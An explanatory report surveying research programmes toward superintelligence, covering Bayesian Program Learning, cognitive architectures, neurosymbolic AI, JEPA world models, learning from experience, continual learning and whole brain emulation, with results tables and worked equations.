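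BPL learns a new character by inferring from one image which programs could have produced it. A capital T might consist of two strokes, or of a stem and two half-bars. If both programs reproduce the image equally well but the prior makes the two-stroke version 20 times as probable, that version is still 20 times as probable given the image. There are far too many programs to check them all, so a fast procedure generates candidates from the lines in the image and the model refines the best few.

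BPL can then test whether a second image shows the same character. It adjusts its best programs to fit the new image and calculates $\log P(I_2 \mid I_1)$, the log probability of the second image given the first. In one example from the paper, the matching image scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794.

In the main test, people and programs were given one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The programs were first trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets or, in a harder version, on characters from only five.

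| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.0% and 4.3% |
| Siamese network (trained to compare two images) | 8.0% | not given |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3% and 24.0% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | not given |

(The second column has two figures because the researchers used two different sets of five alphabets.)

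People answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so they might have done better if they had taken more time. Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL to see which ones mattered. Its error rate rose to 14.0% when it could use only a single stroke, and to 11.0% when it could no longer use what it had learned about how much examples of a character usually vary.

BPL could both recognise and draw characters. Judges compared nine of its versions of a new character with nine drawn by people. They identified the machine's versions only 52% of the time, and 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Accuracy rose to 59% when judges watched the strokes being made, so the way BPL drew was slightly less human than its finished characters.

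BPL learned from recorded pen strokes while the neural networks saw only images, so comparing their results doesn't separate the benefit of BPL's structure from the benefit of better data. BPL's designers also built in knowledge of pens and strokes that is useless for recognising a dog. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off in systems that learn programs. A specialised language makes good programs easier to find but limits what the system can express.

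Three years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reported that neural networks had improved mainly on easier versions of the test. One popular method had an error rate of 4.0% when it chose between characters from different alphabets after training on 4,800 characters, many of them rotated copies. On the original test, where the choices came from a single alphabet, its error rate was 13.7%, or about 30% when it was trained on only five alphabets. Another network had an error rate of 1.5% within single alphabets, but it needed rotated and distorted copies of the training characters. Nobody had built a new system that attempted all five Omniglot tasks, which include drawing and inventing characters. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) questioned whether a system needs earlier training at all. Its method drew convincing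 characters without training on other alphabets, and it classified characters well, though not excellently.

### Whole minds built from rules

Unlike BPL, which covers a single skill, the cognitive architectures in Müller and Bostrom's survey are designs for a whole mind. They grew out of work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) recounts their physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon held that a system that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence, and that any intelligent system must manipulate symbols.

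Newell developed the architecture Soar in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Its working memory holds a description of the current situation, and its procedural memory holds if-then rules. Later versions added a memory for facts and another for past events. On each cycle Soar takes in new information, and every rule that fits the situation fires. Some rules propose actions and others compare them. Soar then picks one action, carries it out and starts again. For example, if a kitchen robot is holding a full kettle but has no cup, its rules might propose fetching a cup or putting the kettle down. If the rules can't settle the choice, Soar treats the deadlock as a problem to solve and stores the solution as a new rule to avoid the same deadlock later.

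ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, is mainly a theory of how people think. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and remembered facts. Each module makes only one item available at a time to a central system, which applies a single rule about every 50 milliseconds. Facts that a person has used often or recently are faster to recall. A model of a child adding 3 and 4 therefore predicts how long the answer will take, and psychologists can compare the prediction with real children's times.

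In both systems, people usually have to supply the initial rules. Transformer describes the same problem in a medical program from the 1970s, which diagnosed bacterial infections using hundreds of rules obtained by questioning doctors. The program left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

Language models offer a way around this, because they can suggest a reasonable next step in situations that no programmer foresaw. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a framework called Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), which puts a language model at the centre of a design much like Soar's. The agent has a working memory and separate long-term memories for events, facts and skills. It can act on the outside world, or act internally by reasoning, retrieving memories or storing new ones. On each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects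 one and carries it out. A travel-booking agent of this type might compare three trains, book one and record that the customer dislikes early departures.

CoALA shows that researchers working on the old architectures asked useful questions about memory and control, even though the model now does the work that handwritten rules used to do. But it is a scheme for describing and organising agents, so it doesn't show that agents designed to fit it work better.

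### The case for combining networks with symbols

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for it since the 1990s, partly based on an experiment in which he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. People who see a few such examples assume the rule is "repeat the input". When Marcus tested the network on odd numbers, it still produced a final 0. The connections to its last output unit had only learned to produce 0, and nothing the network had learned about the other digits transferred to that unit.

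Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, which are placeholders that a rule can operate on regardless of what they contain. He recommends hybrid systems in which neural networks learn from data while symbolic components store knowledge, reason reliably and keep track of individual things.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a working hybrid of this sort. It pairs a language model with Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The model proposes a step, and Lean rejects it if it doesn't follow. Successful proofs become training data. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language, without a formal checker. So a checker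 wasn't essential for finding proofs at that level, but it gives much stronger grounds for trusting them.

Supporters of each view can claim such systems as evidence. A language model that writes a program and runs it has used symbols, but supporters of scaling can reply that it learned to do so from data. The strict neurosymbolic claim, that networks alone can't reason well, looks weak after the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026. The more modest claim, that networks are more reliable when they can use exact tools, has held up well.

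Many problems have no ready-made tool like Lean. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) studies visual puzzles from 1970 in which a solver must find the rule that separates two groups of drawings. The rule may depend on an everyday concept or on precise geometry. The paper's system lets a model reason about possible rules in ordinary language and writes small programs with adjustable settings to help select the right one.

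### Networks that acquired structure through training

The main reply to all these proposals is that ordinary networks can learn the structure they need. The debate goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They argued that symbolic systems guarantee this ability and that neural networks don't, so the networks of the day could not be a good model of the mind.

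Brenden Lake, the lead author of the 2016 programme, later supplied some of the strongest evidence against this conclusion. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni taught small invented languages to people and a neural network. One word might mean a red circle and another "three times", and the learner had to work out combinations it hadn't seen. The network was a standard transformer, the type used in large language models, but it was trained in a new way, on a long series of tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. Memorising them was useless, so the network had to infer the rules from a few examples. People gave the expected answer about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well.

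Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take this as a sign that the right incentives and practice can produce compositional behaviour. Lake and Baroni's network also reproduced the mistakes people made by relying on shortcuts, which a purely symbolic system wouldn't do. Griffiths and colleagues note that a new design alone doesn't solve the problem, because networks given ordinary training on perfectly regular data often fail to generalise. Lake and Baroni's network also struggled when answers had to be longer than those it had practised.

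Large language models acquired many of the same abilities without training designed for them. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Newer models can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. On intuitive psychology, *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison with 1,907 people in which GPT-4 matched or beat them at understanding false beliefs, hints and misdirection but had trouble recognising social blunders. Mao and colleagues warn that such tests measure only behaviour, so they may not distinguish reasoning about minds from imitation.

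One explanation is that the training text already contains the structure, since people write in grammatical sentences, equations and computer code, all of which follow symbolic rules. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that language may be what makes broad abilities possible, in both people and machines.

There is also evidence that networks represent this structure internally. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a puzzle about how a network stores a sentence. If it simply added up the lists of numbers that stand for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the total would be the same for "dogs chase cats". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution. In the slightly extended form that the paper uses, the code for a sentence is

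$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ stands for a word and $r_i$ for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list, so "cats" has a different code as a subject than as an object. $W$ and $b$ rearrange the total without destroying its structure.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the internal codes of small networks and seven large language models. When they replaced the networks' own codes with the ones from the equation, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. They also edited a sentence inside a model, moving "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read that the lawyer was clever. The edits are the stronger evidence because they show that the model uses this structure. But the tests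 of large models covered arithmetic, logic, code and language, the areas best suited to symbols, and provide little evidence about intuitive physics.

These findings support the 2016 programme's claim that intelligent systems need something like compositionality, which Lake and colleagues always allowed a machine might learn. But the findings also remove much of the reason to build such structure by hand, and therefore much of what distinguished the programme from other routes.

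The best remaining argument for this view is that language models need far more data than people do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people need between 10 million and 100 million words to learn a language. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over ten thousand times the higher figure. Language models trained on human amounts of text have a much less impressive command of language.

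Whether this inefficiency matters for superintelligence depends on the task. A company that already has trillions of words of text can make do with a model that learns inefficiently, and a trained model can learn some new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. The inefficiency is more serious where data is scarce and expensive, as in a new field of science or with a robot that breaks when it makes mistakes. If machines need human-like efficiency in those areas, the programme could still matter a great deal.

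### What cognitive science has contributed so far

The neural networks behind the scaling view came partly from psychology. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the perceptron in the late 1950s, was a psychologist. So was David Rumelhart, who helped establish backpropagation in 1986. This method, which developers still use to train almost all large models, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections accordingly. Rothschild points out in *The New Associationism* (2026) that the cognitive scientists who promoted such networks in the 1980s saw them as a theory of the mind. Many of their colleagues disagreed. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that the networks' successes were mostly limited to pattern recognition.

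The influence of cognitive science on other techniques is harder to assess. Mao and colleagues trace several to theories of the mind. These include the attention mechanism in transformers, networks with a form of working memory, and reinforcement learning, which has links to experiments on conditioning. Engineers first used attention in machine translation, to deal with long sentences. The mechanism weights parts of the input by learned statistical associations, while attention in the brain depends on brain networks that direct it deliberately or in response to sudden events. Human attention may have inspired the mechanism, or perhaps only its name.

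Training curricula have had mixed results. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a network learned an artificial grammar only when it started with simple sentences or a short memory, as a child might. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that starting with simple sentences could make learning worse. Lake and Baroni's training on changing languages is a better example of success, because a question from cognitive science led to a method that worked.

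Cognitive science's contribution to evaluation is clearer. Cognitive scientists have long worked out what a mind can do from its behaviour alone, and AI researchers have adopted their tests of false belief, grammar and learning from one example. Griffiths and colleagues want more tests that differ from anything in the training data and treat people and machines fairly. They mention puzzles about transforming coloured grids, a type that François Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. They would compare errors and response times as well as scores, because two systems can get the same score in different ways.

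Recent work suggests that AI and cognitive science have drifted apart in some areas. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that progress in language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how people process language. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) finds more promise in vision, because image generators make it more practical to model how complex scenes produce images, as Bayesian theories of perception require. Rothschild thinks psychology can now learn from AI, whose success makes it more plausible that people also learn largely by gradually correcting errors. He adds that faster hardware and more data would have achieved little if researchers hadn't found ways to turn language, images and games into problems that such learning can solve.

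The ideas that developers adopted were mostly general ways of learning and testing. Detailed theories of what infants know have had far less influence on the largest systems, roughly as one would expect from Sutton's argument about built-in knowledge. This doesn't show that the theories are wrong, because companies with plenty of text have had little reason to try them. Griffiths and colleagues propose a more direct test, training networks on the kind and amount of experience that a child gets. If ordinary networks learned as well as children under those conditions, there would be little need for built-in structure. If they kept failing while networks with such structure succeeded, the case for the 2016 programme would be much stronger.

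## The view that machines must learn from experience and model the world

Children learn by watching things happen that nobody has put into words, and by acting and seeing what follows. Yann LeCun emphasizes watching. He thinks a machine that only learns to predict text can't form an adequate world model. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton emphasize acting. They think a machine that learns only from human data can't get far beyond what people already know. The two positions are compatible, but neither implies the other. A machine could learn a lot of physics from video without ever moving anything, and a Go program can teach itself to play without modeling anything beyond the board.

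### Why LeCun thinks predicting text is not enough

In Paris in September 2026, LeCun repeated his case against language models, arguing that text leaves out most of what everyone can see, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). Plenty of books mention plates falling off tables, but hardly any describe how far a particular plate can stick out before it tips. A month later, in Seoul, he made an exception for mathematics and software but said that in other areas current AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

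Training a network to predict video pixel by pixel, an obvious alternative, makes it try to predict many details that are unpredictable and don't matter. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Drawing the grass takes capacity that the network could have used to predict where a ball will land.

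LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene and never draws the scene itself. The video version works in four steps:

1. **Encode.** A program cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its embedding.
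2. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the embeddings of the hidden blocks.
3. **Compare.** A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the real embeddings. The error is the sum of the differences. If the prediction is (2, 5, 1) and the real embedding is (2, 4, 3), the error is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.
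4. **Prevent collapse.** The networks could cheat by giving every block the same embedding. Every prediction would then be right, and the embeddings would contain no information. The training method has to stop this.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$\big\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ marks the positions of the hidden blocks. The last term contains both defences against collapse. The "stop gradient" operation, sg, prevents training from directly adjusting the copy of the encoder to make its output easier to predict. The copy's weights (its connection strengths) are a slow-moving average, $\bar\theta$, of the main encoder's weights.

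These defences work well in practice but don't rule out collapse, since a constant embedding would still have zero error. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a newer system that deals with the problem more directly by requiring the embeddings to spread out evenly in all directions, which identical embeddings can't do.

### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor was given the current image, the arm's position and its next movement, and had to predict the encoder's embedding of the next image. The robot videos had no task or reward labels, and some showed failed attempts.

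To control a robot, the system gets a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a gripper. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and checks which results come closest to the embedding of the goal picture. It then samples new movements near the best ones, and does ten such rounds. The robot makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture and the process starts again. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds.

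The researchers tested it in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
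| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With only twenty trials, a score of 65% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The robot also did much better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. One difference is that the longer tasks came with two extra pictures of intermediate stages. The system depended on these because its predictions get less accurate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially as it looks further ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

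A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, gives some support to LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never successfully picked up an object and placed it. But it could evaluate only a tenth as many possible movements per round, and this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with it, so a better set-up might narrow the gap.

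The results depart less from the rest of the field than LeCun suggests in his speeches. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and sharper images together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 percentage points, so his method benefits from scale too. The team also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than others of similar size. A JEPA could therefore become a component of language models rather than replace them.

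### AMI Labs and the work since

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. In September 2026 its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building but disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. World Labs, a competitor led by Fei-Fei Li, has released Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. Marble is a more finished product, but it generates the whole scene, which LeCun considers wasted effort.

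The AI Agent Knowledge Base, an online wiki, credits LeCun's team with LeWorldModel, a JEPA from March 2026 that learns directly from pixels without a separately trained encoder. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes LeWorldModel as competitive on simple control tasks but behind systems with pretrained encoders in complex 3D scenes. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, much as infants look longer at impossible events. The model may have learned something about physics, or only that things on a screen usually move smoothly.

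LeWAM, from October 2026, uses a single model to propose actions and predict their results. Balestriero reports success rates of 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%. That is fast progress on the weakness V-JEPA 2 showed, though LeWAM still fails more than half of the long tasks. On physical robots it was competitive with established methods that copy demonstrations. No published work comes close to testing whether such models lead to general intelligence, because a robot that handles cups well could still be unable to do legal work or chemistry.

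### Why Silver and Sutton think human data sets a limit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things, but that human data doesn't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. They add that useful human data is running out. They want data that improves as the learner does, which an agent can produce by acting and observing the results.

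They use history to illustrate the danger of imitation. A machine trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas, and a machine that can't do the same will keep the mistakes of the period it was trained in.

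The agents they propose would differ from a chatbot in four ways. They would learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. They would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through words. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. And they would plan with their own models of the world, perhaps in forms of thought quite unlike human language.

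The point about rewards matters most for the argument. If an expert scores a cake recipe only by reading it, the agent can never learn that a strange-looking recipe is excellent. It can learn this if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. Both rewards depend on human opinion, but the second is an opinion of the actual result.

Imitation can probably take a system further than Silver and Sutton suggest. A system that has learned every field can combine results that no single person has known together, and some discoveries are made this way. Their argument is stronger where progress needs a new observation, as when nobody knows whether a drug is safe.

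### Learning from the next prediction

An agent that acts for months needs to know which of its many actions helped. Sutton's best-known contribution to this problem is temporal-difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward will follow each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate with this rule:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

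Here $s$ is the old situation, $s'$ is the new one and $r$ is the reward received in moving between them. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better the agent's prospects look than it had expected.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1. Both estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

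- **First round.** When the light gives way to the tone, there is no reward and no expectation of any, so the error is 0 and $V(\text{light})$ stays at 0. When the juice arrives, the error is $1 - 0 = 1$, so $V(\text{tone})$ rises to 0.5.
- **Second round.** When the light gives way to the tone, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, so $V(\text{light})$ rises to 0.225. When the juice arrives, the error is only $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and $V(\text{tone})$ rises to 0.75.

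The light now predicts juice even though juice never follows it directly. With more rounds, the prediction error when the juice arrives shrinks towards zero, and the surprise moves to the earliest reliable signal.

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys' brains. Neurons that release dopamine fired when juice came unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due, just as the rule gives a negative error when an expected reward is missing. Transformer concludes that "the very same algorithm powers our dopamine system", which is a little too strong, because dopamine neurons also respond to other things, such as movement and novelty. Still, the match is good evidence that brains use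 something like this rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule, with enough practice, would produce everything else brains can do.

### What AlphaZero shows

AlphaZero is the best example of learning past human level. It started with only the rules of chess, played random moves at first, and saw no human games. In about nine hours it played some 44 million games against itself. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Silver and Sutton point out that it discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

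AlphaZero settles one question, because it shows that a machine doesn't need human examples to surpass people. But it relied on three conditions that rarely occur together outside games:

- **Exact rules.** AlphaZero could calculate precisely which position would follow any move. Nobody can calculate how a class of children will respond to a new way of teaching fractions.
- **A clear winner.** Every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw. A school can measure exam results, but those can rise because teachers drill pupils for the exam.
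- **Free simulation.** A lost game cost nothing and took a fraction of a second of computing. A robot that needs 18 movements to place a cup, at V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds each, would take about 400 years to make 44 million attempts.

Researchers have relaxed the first condition. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of each game and used it to plan, but it still practised in a perfect simulator with a definite score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this type never advanced to open-ended problems. They think this is possible now because agents can use computers and because the world provides many measurable signals, such as profits, heart rates and energy use. If a user asks to get fitter, the agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, with the combination adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction.

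This helps with badly chosen rewards more than with slow ones. Correcting a reward takes many rounds of feedback, and an agent that advises on careers or public policy might wait years for each. A good world model could shorten the wait by letting the agent practise on simulated outcomes. This is where LeCun's programme would be most useful to Silver and Sutton's. But the agent would learn to exploit any mistakes in the model, so it would still need regular experience in the real world.

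### Frozen weights and continual learning

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills throughout a working life without losing old ones. A new accountant who learns in her first week that the firm records travel costs in an unusual way will remember it a year later. Language models usually can't do this. Developers train a model, fix its weights and run copies of it. What a user tells a copy stays in its context (the text it can process at that moment) and disappears when the conversation ends, unless something saves it.

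Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but this tends to damage it. The same weights store many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can overwrite older skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it but requires more computing. A model that changes daily is also hard to test for safety, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

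Ilya Sutskever also cites weaknesses in how models learn when he claims that AI has returned to an age of research. Transformer reports that in late 2025 he dated an earlier age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and described the new period as research again, "just with big computers". During the age of scaling, a company could be fairly confident that a bigger model would be better. He thinks making models bigger now helps much less, so the scarce resource is ideas, especially about why models generalise so much worse than people.

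The rapid gains of 2026 count against anyone who took this to mean that progress would stall, but they don't refute the claim itself, because some of them came from new training methods, which are research. Research and scale are also harder to separate than his two ages suggest, since testing an idea on a large model takes a great deal of compute.

### What language models already learn from experience

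Supporters of language models can reply that much of this programme is already under way. When developers train models by reinforcement on checkable mathematics and code, the reward depends on consequences, as Silver and Sutton want. Silver and Sutton count such work as the start of the era they describe. AlphaProof, for example, began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with its proof checker.

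The new mathematics that AI produced in 2026 supports their prediction that practice would take machines beyond human data. But the systems that produced it were built on models trained on human text, which weakens the case that researchers must abandon that approach to get past its limits. LeCun concedes this point by making an exception for mathematics and software.

Models can also compensate for frozen weights. An agent can write notes to a file and read them later, and a long context can hold months of correspondence. A note would preserve the accountant's rule about travel costs as well as a change to the weights would. Silver and Sutton's own definition of learning includes agents that adapt through their context without any change to their weights.

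Notes work less well for skills. Reading even a perfect account of cycling or surgery doesn't give someone the skill. An agent also has to recognise what is worth writing down and find the note when it matters. How serious these limits are depends on how much of expert work consists of facts and procedures that can be put into words. If most of it does, better note-taking may be enough for a machine to learn a job; otherwise, developers will need a way to update its weights safely.

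### The dates they give

AMI Labs gives the longest definite timescale for its own work. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes a research effort of 5 to 10 years with no product or revenue in the short term, according to BestHub's *Yann LeCun's New AMI Labs Secures $1.03B to Build a World‑Model Alternative*. Counted from 2026, the research programme would end between 2031 and 2036, but this is not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

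Sutskever gave a wider range of 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045, for a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. He made this forecast in the interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which he announced the return to research. Silver and Sutton did not give a year. In April 2025 they called the transition to learning from experience "imminent", but machines could start learning this way long before they surpass people at most things.

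Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024. Investors have put very large sums into both, which shows only that they take the ideas seriously. Silver and Sutton also say their route could be slow even if it works, because an agent that learns from the physical world has to wait for the results of its actions. A drug trial that takes human researchers years would also take a superhuman agent years.

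## The view that the brain itself should be copied

Every human brain carries the results of evolution's slow learning from the physical world, so some researchers want to start from the brain, but they disagree about how much of it to use. NeuroAI researchers want the learning rules and circuit designs that engineers could build into ordinary AI, without needing anything a particular person has learned. Advocates of whole brain emulation want to copy one person's brain in full, and a perfect copy could work even if nobody understood why.

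### Borrowing the brain's methods

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues argue that AI has concentrated on games and language, skills that are especially well developed in humans or unique to them, and has neglected the abilities that all animals share after more than 500 million years of evolution. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. To pass, an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as the living one. An artificial squirrel, for example, would have to leap between branches and recover when it slips.

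No current robot comes close to a squirrel's physical skills, so the test exposes a weakness. But the systems that solved the hardest FrontierMath problems in 2026 couldn't pass it, so a machine evidently doesn't need those skills to do superhuman mathematics. It might need them to surpass people in laboratory work or surgery.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want a model not only to match behaviour but also to have internal activity that resembles a brain's as closely as one individual's brain activity resembles another's. This is a sensible standard for a theory of the brain, but it would be a handicap as a design rule for superintelligence. Feather and colleagues themselves say the brain isn't necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

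Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in detail for brain-like AGI in a 2022 series of essays, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts life with almost no useful knowledge and learns from scratch. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly innate and supply the drives, such as hunger and pain, that steer this learning. If he is right, researchers need to discover only a learning algorithm and a suitable set of drives. They would not have to copy an adult's knowledge, because the machine would acquire its own.

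The size of the genome gives this some support. Its 3 billion letters hold at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other). But a short algorithm can be very hard to find. A foal stands within hours of birth, which suggests that at least some animals inherit more than drives. Byrnes's route also has to compete with learning algorithms that already work and companies spend billions on improving.

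### The 2008 roadmap for emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the plan against which researchers still measure progress. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

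The roadmap has three stages:

1. **Scan.** Technicians photograph thin slices of a preserved brain with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford concluded that the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
2. **Translate.** Software corrects distortions, follows each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies the types of cell. It then estimates the values a working model needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts, and stores everything in a database.
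3. **Simulate.** A computer updates every neuron in the database moment by moment and connects the model to a virtual or robotic body. People deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days, so a brain without a body would probably not function for long.

None of this requires a theory of intelligence, just as photocopying a page doesn't require knowing the language it's written in. It does require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that above some level of detail the smaller parts no longer matter individually. Computers have this property, since a programmer can predict what a program will do without tracking electrons, but turbulent fluids don't. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

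### How much computing power a brain needs

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail and estimates the computing power needed for eight of them. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how much would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks with software of any kind. He thinks $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed.

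| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second | Multiple of Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in classic AI | no estimate | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | no estimate | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 1 |
| 4 | Spikes (electrical pulses) of single neurons | $10^{18}$ | 1,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 10 million |
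| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | $10^{25}$ | 10 billion |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | $10^{26}$ | 100 billion |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ | 1 trillion |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | $10^{30}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| 10 | Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | $10^{28}$ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | – |

Most of the spread comes from not knowing which level is necessary. The workshop's consensus was level 4 to 6, and level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

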